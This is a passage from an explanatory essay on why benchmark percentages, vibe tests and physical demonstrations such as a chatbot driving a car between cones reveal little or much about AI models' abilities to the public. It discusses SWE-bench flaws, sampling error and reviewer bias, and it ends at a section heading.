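# Physical tasks such as driving a real car as public tests of what AI models can do

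## How outsiders learn what an AI model can do

In September 2026 a general-purpose AI model, the kind people use to write code and draft documents, steered a real car through a course of traffic cones and parked it. Within weeks, news outlets were covering the drive for general readers. *Inžinierius patikėjo tikro automobilio valdymą ChatGPT, Claude ir Grok*, for example, ran in the business section of the Lithuanian news site 15min. Readers could follow what the car had done without knowing how researchers test AI models.

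The usual measurements of AI models are percentages on standard tests, and those percentages mean very little to outsiders. The public might learn more from tests such as driving a real car, in which a model attempts an ordinary physical task and anyone can see how it went.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In autumn 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. "General-purpose" means the developer did not train the model for a single job, so the same model can summarise a contract or describe a photograph.

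On its own, a model only turns an input, such as text or images, into an output. It needs software to carry out any action the output specifies. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such software. The model specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a program, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model then generates the next step.

A harness is the software around a model. It supplies tools, instructions and memory, and passes on the model's actions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses that programmers use every day. Any test of an agent therefore tests both the model and its harness. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), which reports the driving test, says that its ranking compares combinations of model and harness, because each harness adds its own instructions, tool interface and delay.

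People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks average the results over many tasks into a single aggregate score. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, measures the share of software problems that a model fixes.

### Scores, trials and demonstrations

People outside the field can learn what a new model can do by reading its published scores, trying it, or watching someone else use it.

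Benchmark scores are the official way for outsiders to learn what an AI model can do. OpenAI reports results on a range of benchmarks with each new model, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026). Ganhotra (2026) complained in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies choose their coding tools by the same scores that labs use to promote their models.

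People can try a model themselves by asking it a few favourite questions. This is a vibe test, an informal judgement with no fixed tasks or scoring rule. The programmer Simon Willison is known for asking new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and in October Willison (2026) published a grid of pelicans from four current OpenAI models at every reasoning-length setting. People can also test a model more seriously by using it for their own work for days or weeks.

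In a demonstration, a presenter picks the task and shows the outcome, often on video. The presenter can choose a flattering task and show only the best of many runs. Ramabadran told Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, that the three engineers got the idea for the driving test after seeing demonstrations in which models produced a painting, moved objects and built 3D scenes. Their test combines a video that anyone can watch with a fixed course and a scoring rule, and they released the records of every scored attempt, including the failures.

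All three routes appear in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a short note from July by Willison (2026). He reported that the new Anthropic model led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, and that Anthropic's announcement included an anecdote about a test task that started from a drawing of a machine part. He had not yet tried the model himself, so he was relying on the ranking and the anecdote.

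### What makes a result legible

A result is legible when a person without technical training can interpret it correctly. This takes three things:

1. The reader can say what the model did.
2. The reader can judge how hard it was.
3. The reader can draw a correct inference about what else the model can do.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, and it is the reason tests matter. Hardly anyone cares whether a model can fix the particular bugs in a benchmark or reach the end of one particular parking lot.

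Someone who reads that a new model scored 80% on a coding benchmark learns that it solved four fifths of the tasks, but not what the tasks were or whether a professional would need ten minutes or a week to do one. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, observed in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, that nobody knows whether moving from 84% to 85% is as hard as moving from 40% to 41%. He added that a perfect score may be out of reach on many tests because the questions contain errors.

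Even specialists have trouble judging what a benchmark score is worth. OpenAI published the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) then reported that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, because of flawed tests and because material from it had leaked into training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI needed an audit to find out what the scores were worth, and a newspaper reader has no practical way to do one.

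The test of parking a car between cones meets the first condition almost entirely, because viewers can see where the car started, the route it took and that it stopped in the marked space. They cannot see how the work was divided between the model, which chose steering and speed, and the driver-assistance software, which turned those choices into movements of the wheel and pedals. The test seems to meet the second condition too. Ramabadran and his co-authors remark that sixteen-year-olds can steer round such a course in well under a minute, and most adults can check that against their own experience.

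Viewers may misjudge an AI model's abilities if they assume that it finds the same tasks hard as people do. The engineers cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that skills that are effortless for humans, such as perception and movement, are among the hardest to reproduce in machines. For a person, driving slowly round an empty parking lot is far easier than repairing unfamiliar software, but for the models of 2026 the order is reversed. A viewer might therefore wrongly conclude that a model that struggles to park must be hopeless at programming. Judging by human difficulty can also make the driving seem less impressive than it is. Gault opened his article by conceding that a car driving itself round a parking lot may not sound impressive any more, and had to explain that a general-purpose chatbot was driving, with none of the training that goes into a Waymo or a Tesla.

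The parked car meets the first condition well and the second reasonably well, if someone adds a sentence of background. Whether it meets the third is unclear. A teenager who can handle the cones will probably be ready for quiet streets after some more lessons, because human driving skills go together in familiar ways. The video gives no evidence about whether a model's skills go together in the same way.

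### An argument in four premises

The case for physical tests comes down to this:

1. Outsiders cannot learn from aggregate scores what a model can do.
2. Personal trial rarely separates a model from its successor.
3. An everyday physical task has a visible outcome and a familiar difficulty.
4. What viewers infer from the outcome is true of the model.

Therefore physical tests make the capability of AI models legible.

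None of the writers cited here makes the whole argument. The list combines their separate claims, some of which they made well before the drive and without cars in mind. The first two premises, that the ordinary ways for outsiders to learn about a model fail, give a reason to want another way. If those premises were false, physical tests could still be legible, but there would be less need for them. The conclusion rests on the third and fourth premises, which together cover the three conditions of legibility.

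Willison (2025) gives the fullest statement of the first two premises in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. He noted that models now beat each other on SWE-bench Verified by single-digit margins, and asked what such a margin means for the problems he solves every day. He had just spent a weekend programming with an advance copy of Claude Opus 4.5. When his access ran out, he went back to an older, smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept working at the same pace. He could not say with confidence that his work had shown a difference between the two, though he did not deny that the new model was better. He partly blamed himself, because he had run out of tasks just beyond what the best models can do.

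The programmer Sean Goedecke is more critical of scores. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, he argues that companies have so much riding on scores that every new model launches with strong ones, whatever its merits. He also distrusts vibe tests, and considers real work the only sound test, though a slow one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 was received very negatively at launch, and he took three months to conclude that it was a very strong model for agentic work.

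Mollick partly disagrees with both premises. He agrees that it is often unclear what a single benchmark measures, but benchmarks together seem to him to track some underlying ability, and their trend matches tests of AI on real professional work. He also thinks that people who use many models learn to sense the differences between them, though he grants that these judgements are idiosyncratic and based on feelings. His objection narrows the first premise, because outsiders can learn from the scores that models are improving, and roughly how fast, but not what any of them can do. It weakens the second premise less, because he trusts the impressions of practised users, while the argument concerns everyone else.

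Users sometimes notice right away that a new model differs in something other than capability. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that it could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback was negative. People who tried the model learned something about what it was like to work with, but little about the hardest problem it could solve. The second premise is therefore safest as a claim about capability alone.

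The main evidence for the third premise comes from the engineers who built the test. Ramabadran told Gault that it would be "pretty shocking" for people to see that models can now drive a real vehicle, even slowly and among cones. Later in the interview, in a part reproduced by Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026), Mahns explained that most people who know ChatGPT have used it only for office work at a computer. Neither engineer says in these remarks that the public cannot understand benchmark scores. Ramabadran and colleagues do criticize digital benchmarks in their paper, but for saturation, which means that within a few years of release the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Saturation is a problem for researchers, and it can occur even when the public can easily understand a benchmark's scores.

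A better explanation of why an everyday task might work for lay viewers comes from Goedecke, who was writing about conversation and code. He imagines judging chess engines with no objective measure of chess ability. As a weak player, he would notice their progress only until they beat him every time. After that they would seem to stop improving, although modern engines have twice the rating of those from the 1980s. People can judge performance at tasks they do better themselves. Models overtook most of the public in programming and mathematics some time ago, but nearly every adult driver still drives better than the models in the parking lot. On this account, driving will stop working as a public test once models drive better than their audience, because viewers will again be unable to tell a good model from a better one.

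Willison comes closest to asking for a test like the drive. He wanted AI companies to release each new model with concrete examples of tasks it can do that its predecessor could not. DrivingBench includes such an example, since GPT-6 Astra finished the course and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. But a text prompt would have satisfied him, and his own example of an unmistakable advance was an image generator that could suddenly draw usable infographics. His request supports tests with concrete results, but not specifically tests that use a physical machine.

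The fourth premise has the fewest defenders. Ramabadran and colleagues claim that the abilities which held the models back, such as spatial reasoning and acting under delay, matter for physical AI well beyond driving. That claim concerns what the test measures, and it could be correct even if viewers draw quite different lessons. Ramabadran cautioned that the point was never to show that plugging ChatGPT into a car is practical, and the paper concedes that each model had only one independent trial.

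Other reports were less careful, some overstating the result and others understating it. The headline of 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* announced that GPT-6 had passed a stage of the Chinese driving test, and the article suggested that the result might wipe out the advantage self-driving companies get from their driving data. Another Chinese article, 钛媒体's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), pointed out that the engineers had followed no country's licensing standard and had used an empty parking lot. On a Ukrainian news site, Позняковская's *ИИ не смог управлять даже Corolla* (2026) said that AI could not manage even a Corolla and that eight of eleven runs had ended in crashes. The engineers report that the safety driver braked in each failed attempt and that there were no collisions.

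## What a SWE-bench percentage does and does not tell an outsider

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model solved 80% of its 500 small programming problems, each graded pass or fail. What an outsider can learn from the score depends on the problems.

### One problem, from bug report to grade

SymPy is a free Python library that does algebra. Someone reported that its kernS function, which reads formulas typed as text, crashed on (2*x)/(x-1). Programmers call such a report an issue. SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added a test to catch it if it came back. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses the bug as an example of a good benchmark item.

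A model that attempts the item receives the text of the issue and SymPy's repository, the project's full code, as it stood before the fix. The model can search, run and edit the code, and then it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests used to grade the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this item, one such test runs kernS on the formula from the bug report and compares the result with the correct expression. Other tests passed before the fix and should still pass, which helps catch patches that break something else. Nobody reads the patch, and the item counts as solved only if every test passes.

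Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from twelve open-source Python projects. Many of its items were unfair, with vague instructions or tests that rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each item, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3%. From the rest OpenAI chose 500, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. A score of 80% on this set therefore means that the model's patches passed the hidden tests for 400 of the 500 tasks.

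### Which problems, and how long they take

The percentage doesn't show which 400 items the model solved, and the items are an unusual selection. Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed them for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They found, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that five projects supply more than 80%. About 87% are bug fixes, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The selection method favours small, well-defined problems, because each item needed an accepted fix that came with tests, and reviewers then removed the vaguely worded ones.

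Most of the items are also short. The developers who checked them estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated one to four hours for 8%, and longer for only three items. The human fixes for the shortest group changed five lines of code on average. These estimates are rough. Engineers who attempted four of the under-15-minute items for the research organisation METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

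Only 45 of the 500 items would take a person more than an hour. A model that scores 80% has failed 100 items, which could include all of the long ones or none of them. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer who wanted help with half-day jobs, but the score doesn't show it.

The harness, the software around the model, also affects the score. Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while the model's developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the difference between an old percentage and a new one may therefore come from a better harness.

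### Whether anyone would use the patch

The hidden tests check what the code does. The people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. These maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request or PR.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 items. The patches came from five models, the newest from autumn 2025, and most of them had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their review more lenient than usual.

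Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. They turned some down for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

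The comparison is hard on the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The models are also old by now, and METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was widening, so subtracting 24 points from a current score would not reliably give the share of usable patches. But an outsider who takes "solved" to mean "ready to use" will overestimate the model, and can't tell from the score by how much.

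### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Errors in the benchmark can also push scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the February statement that withdrew the company's support for the benchmark, reports an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found serious faults in 59.4%, usually tests that required something the issue never mentioned. In one case the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a model that solved the problem without creating a function of that name would fail.

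That comes to about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% after checking 40 of the items that five leading entries had failed to solve. All of these items had already passed OpenAI's own triple review.

In June 2026 the testing firm Vals AI ran Anthropic's newest model on SWE-bench Verified. *Claude Fable 5* (Vals AI, 2026) gives the model's score as 95%, or 25 failures on 500 items. OpenAI's engineers had judged some of these items extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If OpenAI's count of them is right, the model must have passed at least 57 of them.

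Leaked answers are one possible explanation. The projects are public, so their code and later fixes end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about benchmark items and found that each could recall fixes or problem texts it should not have known. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of both from an item's identification number alone. But a strong model might also correctly guess what a project's developers would name a function, and OpenAI's engineers may have judged some items too harshly. Any mix of these three explanations could account for the 95%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

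SWE-Bench Pro, its intended successor, had similar problems. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then had engineers examine the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and they judged 249 of them broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

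### How big a gap has to be

Willison asked what a single-digit margin between two models' scores means for his work. Sometimes it means nothing, because a gap of that size can arise by chance.

If the 500 items are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar bugs, a model that can fix 80% of the pool will score a little above or below 80% on the sample, depending on which bugs were drawn. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

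Comparing two models involves two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 5 points. So if one model scores 80% and another 83%, the totals alone don't show that the second is better at fixing such bugs.

Both models attempted the same 500 items, but this calculation treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. Only the items that one model solved and the other failed are evidence of which is better. If the 83% model solved 25 items that the other failed, and failed 10 that the other solved, its lead is still 15 items, or 3 points. But the margin of error shrinks to about 2.3 points, so the lead is probably real. If the models had instead differed on 115 items, with the 83% model ahead on 65 and behind on 50, the lead would still be 3 points, but the margin of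 error would be about 4.2 points.

Anyone who wants to compare models this way needs the result for every item, which a table of percentages in a launch announcement does not include. Epoch AI publishes the full record of most runs it carries out itself.

The formula also accounts only for chance in which items are in the test, and differences in how people run a test can matter more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the gap to test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report them.

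### Unequal steps and saturation

A gap between two SWE-bench scores can be far too large to be luck and still be hard to interpret, because every task counts equally, however long it takes. By the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a model that goes from solving none of the 15-minute fixes to solving all of them gains 39 points, while doing the same for tasks of one to four hours, surely a greater achievement, adds 8. The three longest tasks together are worth 0.6 points.

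Designers of school exams have long faced the same problem. In a standard model of test scores, known as item response theory, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the person or model, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates abilities close to D. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Now let ability rise in equal steps, each of which adds one to a(C − D). The expected score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first step is worth 23 points and the fourth only 3.

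Scores saturate because large differences in ability barely change the score at the top of the curve. A clear example is *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which launched a model built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It reports results on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
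|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

These six models score within five points of each other on the older version, with Cognition's own model first. GPT-6 Astra's score is more than double SWE-2's on the newer, harder version. Someone who saw only the older results would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered.

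Faulty items make high scores harder to interpret. A model that scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified has failed 50 items, but OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 items are faulty, so all 50 failures could be due to faulty items.

### Indices that combine many benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tracking progress for longer than that requires linking old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch tries to do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it computes from the results of 41 benchmarks.

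The index is built on item response theory rather than a plain average, because few models have taken all the tests and an average would favor models that had taken only easy ones. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder. With enough of these overlaps, a statistical procedure can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model on one scale, even for models that have never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method.

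The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. It warns that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves", but differences between them are meaningful. A rise of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and when the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as METR measures it. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

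The index deals with the unequal steps, at least in principle, and an outsider can use it to see how fast the field is moving. It doesn't show what a model can do. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified refers to 400 bugs that someone could look up, but an index score of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5", which is useful only to people who already know what GPT-5 could do. Close rankings are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with overlapping 90% intervals.

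Other firms also publish composite scores. Vals AI put Claude Fable 5 at 75.15% on its Vals Index, and Artificial Analysis ranks models by its own index. A reader can't interpret such a number without knowing which tests it includes, how much each one counts and what a point represents.

### What the scores are good for

Despite these faults, benchmarks have some advantages over demonstrations. Once the tests exist, a computer can grade 500 patches without anyone having to read them, and another group can run the same items again. With 500 items, the margin of error is a few percentage points, whereas DrivingBench gave each model one independent trial. Because the items are public, their answers can leak, but OpenAI and Epoch AI were also able to check them one by one and publish the problems they found.

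Specialists do learn from the scores. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect results on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects without help. METR, whose study did much to lower confidence in the benchmark, added that benchmarks are still informative and useful for comparing models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results because the benchmark's own team, rather than the labs, had run the models.

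Outsiders therefore cannot learn what a model can do from a bare percentage, but they can learn much more once someone describes the items. Anyone can follow the sentence "It fixed four out of five bugs, most of which would take a programmer less than an hour," although it leaves out the leaks and the faulty tests. News reports and launch announcements could include such a sentence without a physical test such as driving a car.

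### A benchmark that asks for mergeable code

Cognition has tried to close the gap that METR found. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer also listed the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Some of these criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as style.

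The current version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also places more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a good programmer would fix both, and so must the model. Cognition published these scores for the new version and the previous one:

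| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version spreads the models over 28 points instead of 11. Cognition has a commercial interest here, but its own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

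For a programmer choosing a model, this is a clear improvement on SWE-bench Verified, but a layperson gains less from it. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for quality, so the share of changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as the 45.5% score and is probably higher. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders cannot look at them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

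Much of what FrontierCode measures would be invisible to the public. In one task from the first version, the model had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so anyone watching it run would have thought the model had succeeded. But if someone later changed the function, only the first line of each warning would change. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the model scored zero.

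## Why a short trial rarely shows which of two models is better

The second premise is that people who can't make sense of the scores can try the new model, but a short trial rarely shows whether it is better than the old one. This is true for small improvements, largely because a few prompts aren't enough to reveal them, but not for large ones.

### What people try when a model comes out

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found that users who run a vibe test personalize both the prompts they try and the standards they use to judge the answers. Of the 51 volunteers surveyed, 82% had run a vibe test. They most often tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. To judge the answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at fit with their way of working. Almost all the volunteers were AI specialists or other technical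 people, so the general public may well test models differently.

Some testers set an open-ended challenge. Before Claude Fable 5.2 launched in November, Mollick asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). It made a video with a twist ending, which he thought matched the work of a human expert. A success like this shows something the model can do, but it can't show an improvement unless the older model gets the same prompt.

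Other testers give every model the same prompt. The best known of these prompts is Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code that gives the position, shape and colour of every part, so the model has to work out where the wheels, the frame and the bird's legs go. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison wrote that he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found the usual leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying.

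A model that draws a good pelican can write working picture code and fit the parts of an odd scene together, but a bad pelican shows only that the model failed once. Neither result is a reliable guide to anything else. In April, a 21 GB Alibaba model running on a laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's flagship Claude Opus 4.7, as Willison reported in *Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (2026). In November, Willison got pelicans from Meta's Muse Ember that were about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. Setting Ember to reason for longer didn't reliably improve its pelicans.

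Drawing a pelican on a bicycle would stop being an informative test if AI companies trained their models to do it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that he would catch them by asking for other animals on other vehicles and seeing the quality drop. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check. He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times per combination, and a language model graded the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After he adjusted for how hard each animal and vehicle is to draw, no company's model was significantly better at that pairing.

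His margins of error were wide, about 0.6 points either way, so he could have missed a small boost. He also could not detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawing in general, which he says Google does openly. Such training would improve the model's pelicans without making it better at unrelated tasks such as contract law.

### Walk or drive to the car wash

Trick questions are quicker to judge than drawings. In one that spread online in early 2026, a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model once, and 42 answered "walk".

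He then asked each model ten more times. Only five of the eleven that had passed were right every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so a user who asked once could easily have got either a right or a wrong answer. Perplexity's Sonar had passed at first by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

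A failure is informative, because it shows that the model gave the short distance more weight than the purpose of the trip. But the results don't match general ability. Google's small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both successors to GPT-5, were wrong every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, only 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

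The question also becomes a less useful test as it spreads. Web pages now give and explain the answer, so a later model might pass because the puzzle was in its training data. A tester can change the errand or the distance, but one more pass or failure on the new version is still a single result.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a new model is better, meaning that a user who saw both models' answers would prefer the new one's on 55% of prompts. If the user tries 20 prompts, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a slightly biased coin. The new model has a 16% chance of winning exactly ten and a 25% chance of winning fewer. So about 41% of users who run this test will see the better model tie or lose.

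To detect such a preference reliably takes far more prompts. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of comparisons needed is approximately

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is the share of prompts on which the new model's answer is better. The gap between p and one half is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

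| Prompts on which the new model is better | Chance that it wins no more than half of 20 | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 41% | about 780 |
| 60% | 24% | about 190 |
| 70% | 5% | about 47 |
| 80% | 0.3% | about 20 |

If a user prefers the better model's answer 80% of the time, an evening's trial is enough to show which model is better. At 55%, a user who compared ten pairs of answers a day would need eleven weeks, and a newer model might be out by then.

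Judges do sometimes prefer one model's answers close to 55% of the time. In one of Itzhak and colleagues' experiments, judges compared answers from two Alibaba models, one more than twice the size of the other. When judging on behalf of a beginner, they preferred the larger model's answer just 54% of the time.

Published trials are often no bigger than private ones. The YouTuber Nate Herk spent 100 hours comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in 15 scenarios, and Astra won ten. The news site AInauten summarised the result and commented that ten out of fifteen is not solid evidence. If the models were equally good, one of them would still win at least ten of the fifteen about 30% of the time.

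The choice of prompts can hide even a big improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. If one in ten of a user's prompts is that hard, and the stronger model wins 90% of those and half of the rest, it wins 54% overall. The user would need about 1,200 of their usual prompts to detect the difference, but only a dozen hard ones. Most people don't have a dozen hard problems ready whose answers they can check, and even Willison had run out of them.

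People do notice large improvements. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, the blogger Pawel Jozefiak, who runs an AI agent every day, counted three models in twelve months that had made him stop and say "whoa" (Jozefiak, 2026). Those three were a small fraction of the models released in that time.

### Why more prompts may not help

The arithmetic holds only if the user judges every pair of answers fairly. A biased user who tries 780 prompts will become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

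Most people know which model they are using. They have seen the price and the launch video, and many have a favourite company, so their judgement may be biased. Jozefiak declared his own bias towards Claude before he praised its rival. Hiding the models' names removes this bias, but hardly anybody does that at home. People usually try the new model for a few days and compare it with their memories of the old one.

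A company may also release a new model together with a new app, different instructions or a different default for how long the model reasons, so the model may not be the only thing that has changed. The harness can matter a great deal too, as the DeepSeek results on SWE-bench showed. A faster model may also seem more intelligent because it is more pleasant to work with. Fable 5.2, for example, produces output up to 30% faster than its predecessor.

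Style is hard to separate from substance when comparing models, because users can reasonably care about both. Reviewers of GPT-6 Astra reached different verdicts in September. The newsletter Latent Space tried it on every practical task its writers could think of and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. The review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* praised its writing and designs, but reported better results from Fable 5.1 on complicated apps and found that Astra added text and buttons nobody had asked for. The reviewers had tried different tasks and wanted different things, so both verdicts could be right.

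Itzhak and colleagues reproduced this kind of disagreement in an experiment. They described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard coding problems the way each programmer might ask them. Two models then answered. If only one solution passed the problem's tests, it won. If both or neither passed, other language models chose between them on the programmer's behalf, considering qualities such as clarity and tone.

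One pairing matched GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for the beginner with the original wording and 77% with the beginner's own wording. It won only 6% with a neutral rewording, so the personal details made the difference. By default, GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained itself like a tutor. GPT-5.1 became more competitive on qualities like this when the prompt made clear who was asking.

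A beginner who pasted in textbook exercises would therefore have preferred the weaker model. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judges were language models. Six graduate students agreed well with these judges on the original prompts, but the check on the rewritten prompts was small and inconclusive.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

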